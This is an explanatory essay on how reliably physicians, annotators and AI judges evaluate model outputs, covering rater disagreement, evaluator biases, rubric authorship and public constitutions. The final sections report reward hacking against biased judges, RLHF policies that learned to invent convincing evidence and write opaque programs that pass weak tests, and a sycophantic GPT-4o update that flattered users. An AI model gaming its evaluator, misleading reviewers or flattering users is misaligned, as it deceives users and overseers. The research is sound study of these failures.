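In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked separately without knowing which model wrote each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm.

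The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 is considered poor under a common guideline. It was lowest for "boundaries", or how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can offer.

Averaging several raters makes a score more stable. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of k raters has

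$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Averaging three psychiatrists' scores raises the reliability for boundaries from 0.087 to 0.22, and averaging 32 similar psychiatrists' scores would raise it to 0.75, which is excellent under the guideline. But the average might not represent anyone's judgement. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, and reserved high marks for answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2, so their average for those 163 answers is a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

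The psychiatrists' disagreement is good evidence that experts can apply different criteria while using the same rubric. It doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent, because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once. The intraclass correlation also counts it as disagreement when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another. Some of that disagreement would have disappeared if the psychiatrists had compared two answers instead of scoring each separately, though a psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 would have few preferences to report.

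The psychiatrists disagreed most over answers about hallucinations and suicide, and least over answers about ADHD. Scores for answers about suicide were on average 0.14 points further from their mean than scores for answers about ADHD, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers could not say which psychiatrist was right, and one of them noted that there is no objective test for a good response.

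### Annotations with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't record a stable preference. They start from survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Later research found that people also form preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

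Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets, one of which was PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people around the world. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

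The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Such errors do not seem to be random, so they may not cancel out over many annotators. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

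The best reply is that training can already handle unstable preferences. Someone who picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents. Richer models can also allow for differences between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many preferences that people form on the spot, but they object to treating ratings that reflect no preference or depend on the wording as the same kind of evidence. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

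The critique does not show that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Both datasets also use sliding scales, so annotators have to remember what they meant by a 60 last time, which they would not need to do when comparing two answers. InstructGPT's annotators agreed only about 73% of the time, but their labels still helped produce a model that people clearly preferred. The critique is therefore most convincing for judgements about harm and values. A developer can easily check for inconsistency by showing annotators a few of the same items twice.

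### What swapping the answers can reveal

Repeating a question is easier with an AI evaluator than with a human, because the AI has no memory of its earlier verdict unless the developer supplies it. Google's researchers ran every comparison in both orders to counter order bias, the effect of an answer's position on the verdict. An evaluator that judges 80% of pairs on their merits and picks the first answer in the other 20% will contradict itself on that 20% when the order is reversed. Averaging the two verdicts removes the bias but requires twice as many evaluations, and it doesn't show which answer was better in those pairs.

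Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't help with length bias or self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to favor its own outputs. An answer's length and source stay the same in either order, so the same bias affects both judgements.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured AI evaluators' bias towards answers that look well sourced. They took pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles, citation markers and similar features to one answer in each pair, so the right verdict was a tie. On one set of 200 pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Adding source labels alone swayed the evaluators more than adding length alone, so they seem to have responded more to the appearance of careful sourcing than to the number of words.

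Developers usually correct for length bias statistically, by estimating how much length affects the verdicts and then calculating what the verdicts would be for answers of equal length. This needs no further calls to the evaluator, but it can remove credit that a longer answer earned by being more complete. People also favour longer answers, or at least the qualities that tend to come with length. In Google's comparison of human and AI labels, adjusting for summary length removed much of the trained policies' lead over the starting model.

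Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better. The clearest recent figures concern AI writing in general. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI evaluator built on the Qwen model gave the human reviews 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. These are Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and follow the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model in different units. On the usual scale, a gap of 2,180 points implies that the human review would win about once in 280,000 comparisons.

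Since Qwen and GPT-5.2 come from different companies, choosing an evaluator from another developer would not have prevented this. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, takes a similar precaution. When its AI grader comes from the same developer as a model under evaluation, it also reports that model's rank under a second grader. Comparing the two ranks can expose favouritism towards one company's models, but not a preference that all AI evaluators share.

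Agreement among AI evaluators can be misleading. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an analysis of 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The analysis found that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. When the same researchers had a program rewrite 60 papers, mostly changing the style and adding no experiments, the AI reviewers' scores rose.

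### Removing a bias can remove the verdict

The easiest way to correct a bias is to tell the evaluator to ignore the feature it favours. Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to strict instructions to disregard citations and declare a tie. The strictest prompt eliminated the preference for worse answers with citations. Evaluators still spotted plainly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy.

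Stricter prompts also made the AI judges more likely to miss subtler differences. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under the second-strictest prompt, which resembles instructions in common use, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and nearly all their other verdicts were ties. Under the strictest prompt, which the researchers meant as a stress test, Claude and DeepSeek fell to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5 to 2%.

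Such ties can harm training. If a developer records a tie as a 50% preference, the reward model learns to give the complete answer and the incomplete one the same score. Discarding ties instead removes many of the comparisons that could have taught the policy to make small improvements.

A more expensive remedy avoided most of this loss. It uses two calls. In the first, a model rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. In the second, the evaluator compares the two records. Five evaluators using this method identified the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. It cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. But the first call already does part of the judging, because it identifies missing support.

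### Physicians and AI graders on HealthBench

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, tests models on conversations about health. An AI grader decides whether each answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and physicians made the same decisions on a sample, which allows a direct comparison of human and AI evaluators.

The usual measure of agreement here is macro F1. It scores the evaluator separately on the criteria that an answer met and on those it did not, then averages the two:

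$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{met}}+F_1^{\text{not met}}\right)$$

For "met", TP is the number of criteria that both the evaluator and the reference mark as met, FP is the number that only the evaluator marks as met, and FN is the number that only the reference marks as met. Macro F1 keeps an evaluator from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. If 90 of 100 criteria are met, an evaluator that marks all of them as met is right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 is 0.47.

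*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, used as a grader, scored 0.709 against physicians. This was within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the subject. In a smaller comparison in *JHealthBench-L*, on 52 cases from HealthBench, AI graders scored lower against physicians (0.667 to 0.674) than physicians scored against one another (0.728).

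Newer graders may do better. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 0.759 and the researchers' own judging model scored 0.826. These scores can't be compared directly with HealthBench's because the cases, criteria and physicians differ.

### Scoring an evaluator against people who disagree

Agreement with physicians can't show whether an AI grader is better than they are. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. If each criterion has a right answer and the physicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is right about 86% of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² is about 0.76. A perfect grader would then agree with either physician only 86% of the time, and a grader as accurate as the physicians would agree 76% of the time.

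The problem is worse if physicians share mistakes, because a grader that copied those mistakes would score higher than one that was always right. Some criteria may also have no single right answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* points out that when a benchmark reduces physicians' verdicts to one "correct" label, it marks a grader wrong for agreeing with a reasonable minority.

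Comparing the AI grader with individual physicians makes the test fairer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians judge the same answers and scored each of them against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. The AI grader passed if its score was no lower than the bottom quarter of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error included their average. Passing can qualify a grader as a substitute for a physician, but can't show that it is better.

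*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far an AI evaluator agrees with people without having people label the whole dataset. The method draws 20 random subsets and measures how closely the evaluator agrees with other models on each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its level across the whole dataset. This reduced the human labels needed by 32.5%, but the method takes the human scores as the truth by definition, so it can't test their reliability either.

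One way to compare human and AI evaluators is to test both against known errors rather than opinion. A Polish news report, GeekWeek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* ("AI checked medical studies. Are people no longer needed?"), describes such a test. In 2008, researchers planted methodological errors in three papers on clinical trials, and 607 human reviewers found 27% of them. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended the test to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and even the weakest model found more than half.

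The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody had told them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. The models also had access to newer guidance on clinical trials. And a detection rate alone doesn't show how often an evaluator objects to something that is right. Still, the detection rate is better evidence of validity than any agreement rate, because researchers planted the errors and so didn't have to rely on reviewers' opinions to identify them.

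### Which reviews did the editors prefer?

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared human and AI reviews in research that Times Higher Education reported in 2026. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to review drafts. Claude Opus wrote an equivalent AI review for each human one. GPT-5.5 then judged the pairs by the service's criteria and chose the AI review every time.

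Three former journal editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time, but they saw only 10 of the pairs. If each editor judged all 10, that is 26 of 30 verdicts. If those verdicts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the verdicts covered only 10 pairs. King had expected the study to justify human reviewing, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the result.

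Musgrave's more serious objection, in *The Machine Starts*, is that neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors saw the papers under review, so they couldn't tell whether a criticism was correct. A confident, well-organised review that misread the paper might have won. The study also didn't test whether AI reviews were preferred for their content or their style, even though AI evaluators are known to favour AI-written text. Using GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews guards against self-preference, but *LitReview Arena* suggests this isn't enough. The rubric may also have favoured thoroughness, whereas Musgrave thinks a good reviewer concentrates on the few points that matter most.

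Some evidence from authors, who know their own papers, supports King and Worthington. AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, added AI reviews to its 2026 process and surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey was optional, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Together, the two studies make it likely that AI now writes reviews that many researchers find more useful than human ones. They provide weaker evidence on whether AI's overall verdicts on papers are right.

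### The record by type of task

AI evaluators have a better record than humans at finding verifiable errors. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, James Zou, who has run large experiments on AI reviewing, says AI reviewers are strongest at finding technical problems and inconsistencies, and weaker at judging whether research is new or important. Finding errors requires close reading of every page, which is easier for a model than for a tired reviewer.

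The evidence favours people on fine judgements of merit, though less decisively. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 300 ICLR papers with the conference's decisions. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks. Human reviewers' ratings inform those decisions, so the test favours them. It is unclear whether the models missed a real difference in quality or human reviewers saw one that didn't exist.

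Neither physicians nor AI graders are clearly more reliable at applying written medical criteria. AI graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, or slightly less well, and no one has shown which is right when an AI grader and a physician disagree.

People are, almost by definition, the more reliable judges of what people like. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and Quora's Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They then asked models to write answers for each level. The models added claims, evidence and explanation to make an answer more popular, but popularity on the real sites had more to do with emotion and memorable phrasing. A formula trained on the models' answers to predict their level placed real answers correctly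 only 24% to 26% of the time, about the same as guessing (25%). However, votes are a poor measure of whether an answer is true or useful, and the experiment tested what models write to please people, which may differ from how they judge answers.

No one knows whether human or AI judgements are more reliable when experts hold different standards and the results appear much later. Mental health is the clearest case. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study described an answer that tells someone they are doing fine, which might comfort them now but delay treatment for years. To judge whether that answer was good, a researcher would have to find out what happened to the people who received it, because neither a second psychiatrist nor a better model could tell from the text alone.

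## Who should write the criteria

The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had the same rubric but applied different standards, because the rubric left open how explicitly an answer should state its limits. Someone has to decide what the criterion means and write it down, because more careful evaluation can't resolve that ambiguity. The best person to do this may not be the best evaluator.

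Four kinds of author could write the criteria, and each has an advantage the others lack. A developer knows what the system is for, which laws and policies apply to it, and how earlier versions failed in use. Domain experts know which details determine whether an answer helps or harms. Members of the public know what they want from a system and which trade-offs they would accept. A model has some knowledge of nearly every subject and deep knowledge of fewer, but its main advantage is that it can write separate criteria for 20,000 prompts and add more during training in response to what the model being trained produces.

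### Physicians' rubrics against a model's

Gunjal and colleagues directly compared rubrics written by experts with rubrics written by models. HealthBench includes physician-written rubrics for each of its 5,000 conversations. The researchers set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and used about 3,500 of the rest to train copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy trained on the physicians' rubrics. Two others trained on rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which was given a reference answer with each prompt for one set and only the prompt for the other. The same AI evaluator applied all the rubrics, so the copies differed only in the rubrics used to train them.

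| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from the prompt and a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model with a reference answer did at least as well as the physicians. Its lead of 1.1 points means little, since the researchers report no margin of error and got 37.2% from similar rubrics in another comparison. But the physicians had an advantage, because physicians also wrote the test's rubrics. A criterion that o3-mini included and physicians didn't could earn no points on that test.

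When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answer, they scored 3.9 points lower, barely ahead of a plain rating against that answer. This makes it harder to call the model the author of the criteria, because much of the judgement in them can come from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues treat reference answers as a stand-in for expert supervision, and their other medical training data includes an example about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The model took this clinical judgement from the reference answer and wrote an essential criterion that an answer must recommend about 150 units.

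When the reference answer has little detail, the criteria depend more on the model's own judgement. One science question is about the solubility of boric acid and how "immulcifiers" affect it. No such substance exists. The questioner probably meant emulsifiers, and a chemist writing the criteria would probably have caught the mistake. The reference answer is a single sentence that doesn't mention them, but the model still wrote an important criterion that rewards explaining how immulcifiers change solubility. An answer that pointed out the mistake could therefore lose credit.

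Using a better model to write the rubrics can make up some of the difference. When GPT-4o wrote them from the prompts alone, the trained policy scored 34.2%, close to the result with physicians' rubrics. Policies trained with rubrics from five other models scored between 31.1% and 32.7%.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second test, which used human-written rubrics for everyday requests and for problems in science and mathematics. Policies trained on these rubrics beat policies trained on o3-mini's rubrics on seven of nine measures, and the other two were nearly tied. As before, o3-mini saw only the prompts. On the researchers' own test sets, the policies trained on human rubrics led by about two points, but people wrote those tests in the same style as the training rubrics. On AlpacaEval, where an AI evaluator compares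 answers to ordinary requests, they led 46.4% to 39.5%, but the lead disappeared after adjustment for length.

### What a first draft leaves out

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared a model's rubrics with physicians' rubrics line by line instead of training on them. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote rubrics for HealthBench questions after seeing only the questions. By an automatic measure of similarity, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no adequate match in the model's rubrics, and 56% of the model's criteria had no adequate match in the physicians' rubrics. These rates depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match, so a single case is more informative.

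A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians wrote 14 criteria for judging the answer. Under one, an answer earns points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out first, and not to push the cord back. Under another, it loses 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. The model's 10 criteria cover urgent transfer, warning signs and whom to contact. They are sensible but would fit almost any obstetric emergency, and none gives points for telling her what she can do while she waits.

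The model also misused negative points. In HealthBench, an answer receives the points for every criterion it meets, so criteria with negative points should describe faults. The model gave all its negative points to criteria that described good behavior, such as avoiding treatments that need equipment the post doesn't have. An answer that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17. Errors like this may help explain why physicians' answers averaged slightly below zero under the model's rubrics, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics.

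Physicians make mistakes when they write criteria, too. Their rubric for the same question gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour and takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. An evaluator could easily apply both criteria to the same sentence.

To remedy this, Dhole put physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions into the model's prompt. The share of physicians' criteria without a match fell from 56% to 41%, and the correlation between scores under the two sets of rubrics rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.55. Rubrics for randomly chosen questions helped less (0.47), so the model was learning more than the format. However, the new rubrics were more repetitive. For example, the one for the woman in labour rewards urging transfer and also penalises failing to urge it, which counts the same point twice.

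### Revising criteria before and during training

Neither a physician nor a model can foresee every bad answer that a rubric will let through. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have models look for such answers before training begins:

1. A model drafts a rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacker, also a model, writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If the rubric asks only for the capital of France, the attacker can say that it is Paris, in Asia.
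3. An AI evaluator confirms that the answer earns full marks, and another judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.
5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or stops early when the revisions dry up.

To test the rubrics, the researchers had an AI evaluator apply them to pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. First drafts gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, and revised rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. When a model was asked to describe possible faults without writing an answer that had them, the resulting rubrics scored the better answer higher only 71.7%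 of the time.

The revised rubrics also worked better as rewards. When the researchers trained three small models on rubrics from five methods, the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the researchers did not compare the revised rubrics with rubrics written by people. And if the judge in step 3 mistakes a strength for a fault, the rubric will contain that mistake.

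Yang and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the rubrics, which shows where a more capable model helps. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the accuracy of first-draft rubrics ranged from 61.5% with GPT-4.1 to 85.4% with GLM-5.1, a newer Chinese model. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, all five models' rubrics scored between 72.6% and 75.8%, and GLM-5.1's scored lowest. A model that knows the right answer can write it into the criteria, but that knowledge seems to help much less with what makes one conversational reply better than another.

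Rezaei and colleagues revise rubrics during training instead. At each step, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, and writes new weighted criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both earn full marks until the rubric has a criterion that separates them.

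The added criteria raised scores on the unchanged human-written test rubrics, from 61.0% to 63.2% for everyday requests and from 39.2% to 41.5% for expert problems. A model can therefore help a policy meet people's standards by adding criteria to theirs. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the unadjusted gain.

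Both methods work from actual answers, and a further experiment suggests that this makes harmful criteria easier to spot. In *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics, and two other models had to pick the better version. On HealthBench rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the right version 15% of the time when it read the rubrics themselves and 76% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 40% to 91%. The harmful criterion presumably made the rubric look more thorough. The experiment didn't test people, who might be harder to fool, but anyone who approves criteria without seeing the answers those criteria reward runs the same risk.

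### Criteria learned from experts' work

Experts can also contribute to the criteria without writing them. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders. They preferred the AI's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Under rubrics that GPT-5.6 designed for the task, the AI's version scored higher every time.

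To fix this, the researchers assumed that the published section was better than the AI's version. They had one model write instructions for producing rubrics, find where the resulting rubrics scored the AI's version higher, and revise the instructions. The researchers told the model to look for real differences in quality and ignore superficial signs of human authorship. After seven rounds on sections from eight papers, they tested the instructions on five other papers. The average gap between human and AI scores went from 4.2 points in the AI's favour to 2.8 in the human's.

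The early rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded an introduction that retold the whole paper and penalised human authors for what they had deliberately left out. Later rubrics rewarded selecting material, writing concisely and keeping to the section's purpose. The evaluator in *LitReview Arena* was also better at checking coverage. It agreed moderately well with experts about whether a literature review covered the expected papers, but did poorly at judging the review's structure or whether its claims were supported. The items a text should cover are easy to list, so a model writing criteria may give coverage too much weight.

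The method builds rubrics to favour the human text, so favouring it doesn't show that they capture good writing. That depends on whether people like the writing of a model trained on them, and there is little evidence that people do. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model against the learned rubrics, and Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counts 38 blind human comparisons of it with the untrained model. The researchers made 18 of these, on sections written for their own papers, and preferred the trained model in 16. Readers of short stories preferred it in 19 of 20. These large margins show that the model improved, but nobody compared it with an expert, so they don't show whether the rubrics rank expert and AI writing correctly.

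The method also did much less for Wikipedia articles. On a scale where human writing scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta's researchers partly blame the AI evaluator they used during training. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nonetheless announced the work by claiming that they had "solved the AI slop problem".

### How much a developer has to specify

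A developer can state only the aim and let a model write the criteria. Li and colleagues tested how well this works by having Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 design tests for AI research agents, including the tasks, model solutions and grading criteria. A useful test must be hard enough to distinguish good agents from better ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the test Muse Spark designed without direction. When a person stated in one sentence that the test should check whether a reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's objection, Opus scored 83%. When the person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, it scored 66%. On a second subject, avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed version helped less, lowering the score from 91% to 84%.

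Each test had only ten tasks, and difficulty is one part of quality. The detailed version also came with better sources, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of instructions from that of information. In practice, detailed instructions and better information usually come together. A developer who has watched a system fail can say exactly what to check, as Anthropic did when it rewrote principles that had made its models preachy.

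### A constitution by public vote

The best-known attempt to have the public write the criteria is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened them for some familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, with each voter voting on an average of 34 statements.

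Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers selected statements by a measure of consensus across groups, which is roughly the share agreeing in one group multiplied by the share agreeing in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.36, while a statement with 65% in both scores 0.42. If the groups are the same size, both statements have 65% support overall, but the second scores higher because its support is more even. The researchers left out statements that put the needs of marginalised communities first, or individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups did not agree on them.

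The researchers then removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for an AI evaluator, beginning "Choose the response that". About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

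Anthropic trained one model on each constitution by the same method. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question in positive terms, while the other model might refuse to answer. The constitutions differed in wording and emphasis as well as in values, so the experiment can't show which difference reduced the bias.

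The public showed which principles people with different outlooks both accept, which neither physicians nor a model could have done. But the developer still helped write the criteria, since the researchers chose the platform, set the threshold for consensus and did the rewriting. Participants also voted on statements without seeing the answers that each would reward, the same condition under which models in *Rubrics on Trial* chose so badly. Consensus also tends to favour general principles. An evaluator told to prefer balanced, objective answers still can't tell from that principle whether a patient with severe acidosis should start with 150 units of bicarbonate or 780.

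## What happens when a model is trained against its evaluator

Agreement studies test an evaluator on outputs from models that were not trained against it. During training, however, the policy learns to produce more of whatever the evaluator scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

Training a policy against an evaluator makes the answers the evaluator accepts more common, including worthless ones. Suppose the evaluator is right about 99% of the policy's answers, and its only error is to accept one kind of worthless answer, which makes up the other 1%. On an easy prompt, where 20% of the answers are correct, it accepts 20 correct answers for every worthless one. On a hard prompt, where only 1% are correct, half of the accepted answers are worthless. If the policy can't answer the prompt at all, every accepted answer is worthless, although the evaluator is still 99% accurate.

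Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score for an output y as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where r_true is the output's real quality, B the judge's bias and ε random noise. The noise mostly averages out, but a policy can raise its score by increasing B. In these terms, reward hacking is growth in the average bias while real quality stays flat or falls.

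Since nobody can normally observe B, the researchers added a known one. They gave answers a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and kept the judge's original score for comparison. In six of eight training runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the original score stalled or fell. A small model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

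### Persuading people who are short of time

Under RLHF, a policy can exploit two kinds of error in the reward model. The first is a mistake that people would not make, which anyone who reads the outputs will notice. The second is a mistake that the reward model has learned and people also make, which readers may miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the second kind.

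In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly write a few simple tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computing students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They paid both groups more for correct verdicts.

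| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators put in as much effort as before, and those judging programs wrote slightly more tests. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed them.

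A later re-analysis weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models were given no passage. A policy can't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When the researchers supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy in the Chatbot Arena version rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

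The hacking was also absent when Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but may not fully explain the original hacking. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They found milder cuts in the programming task, and said they would be somewhat surprised if those explained most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied, in a statement published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that such cuts are common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

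The human measurements are still valid, since people did approve more of the trained models' wrong outputs. But for the passages, the policy usually lacked the information it needed to be right, and the reward model couldn't detect whether it was. The study is therefore good evidence of what training does when the reward can't track correctness, but not of how often ordinary RLHF has that problem. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, and the models improved at the task and misled people far less often when wrong.

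### When users' ratings joined the reward

The clearest case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

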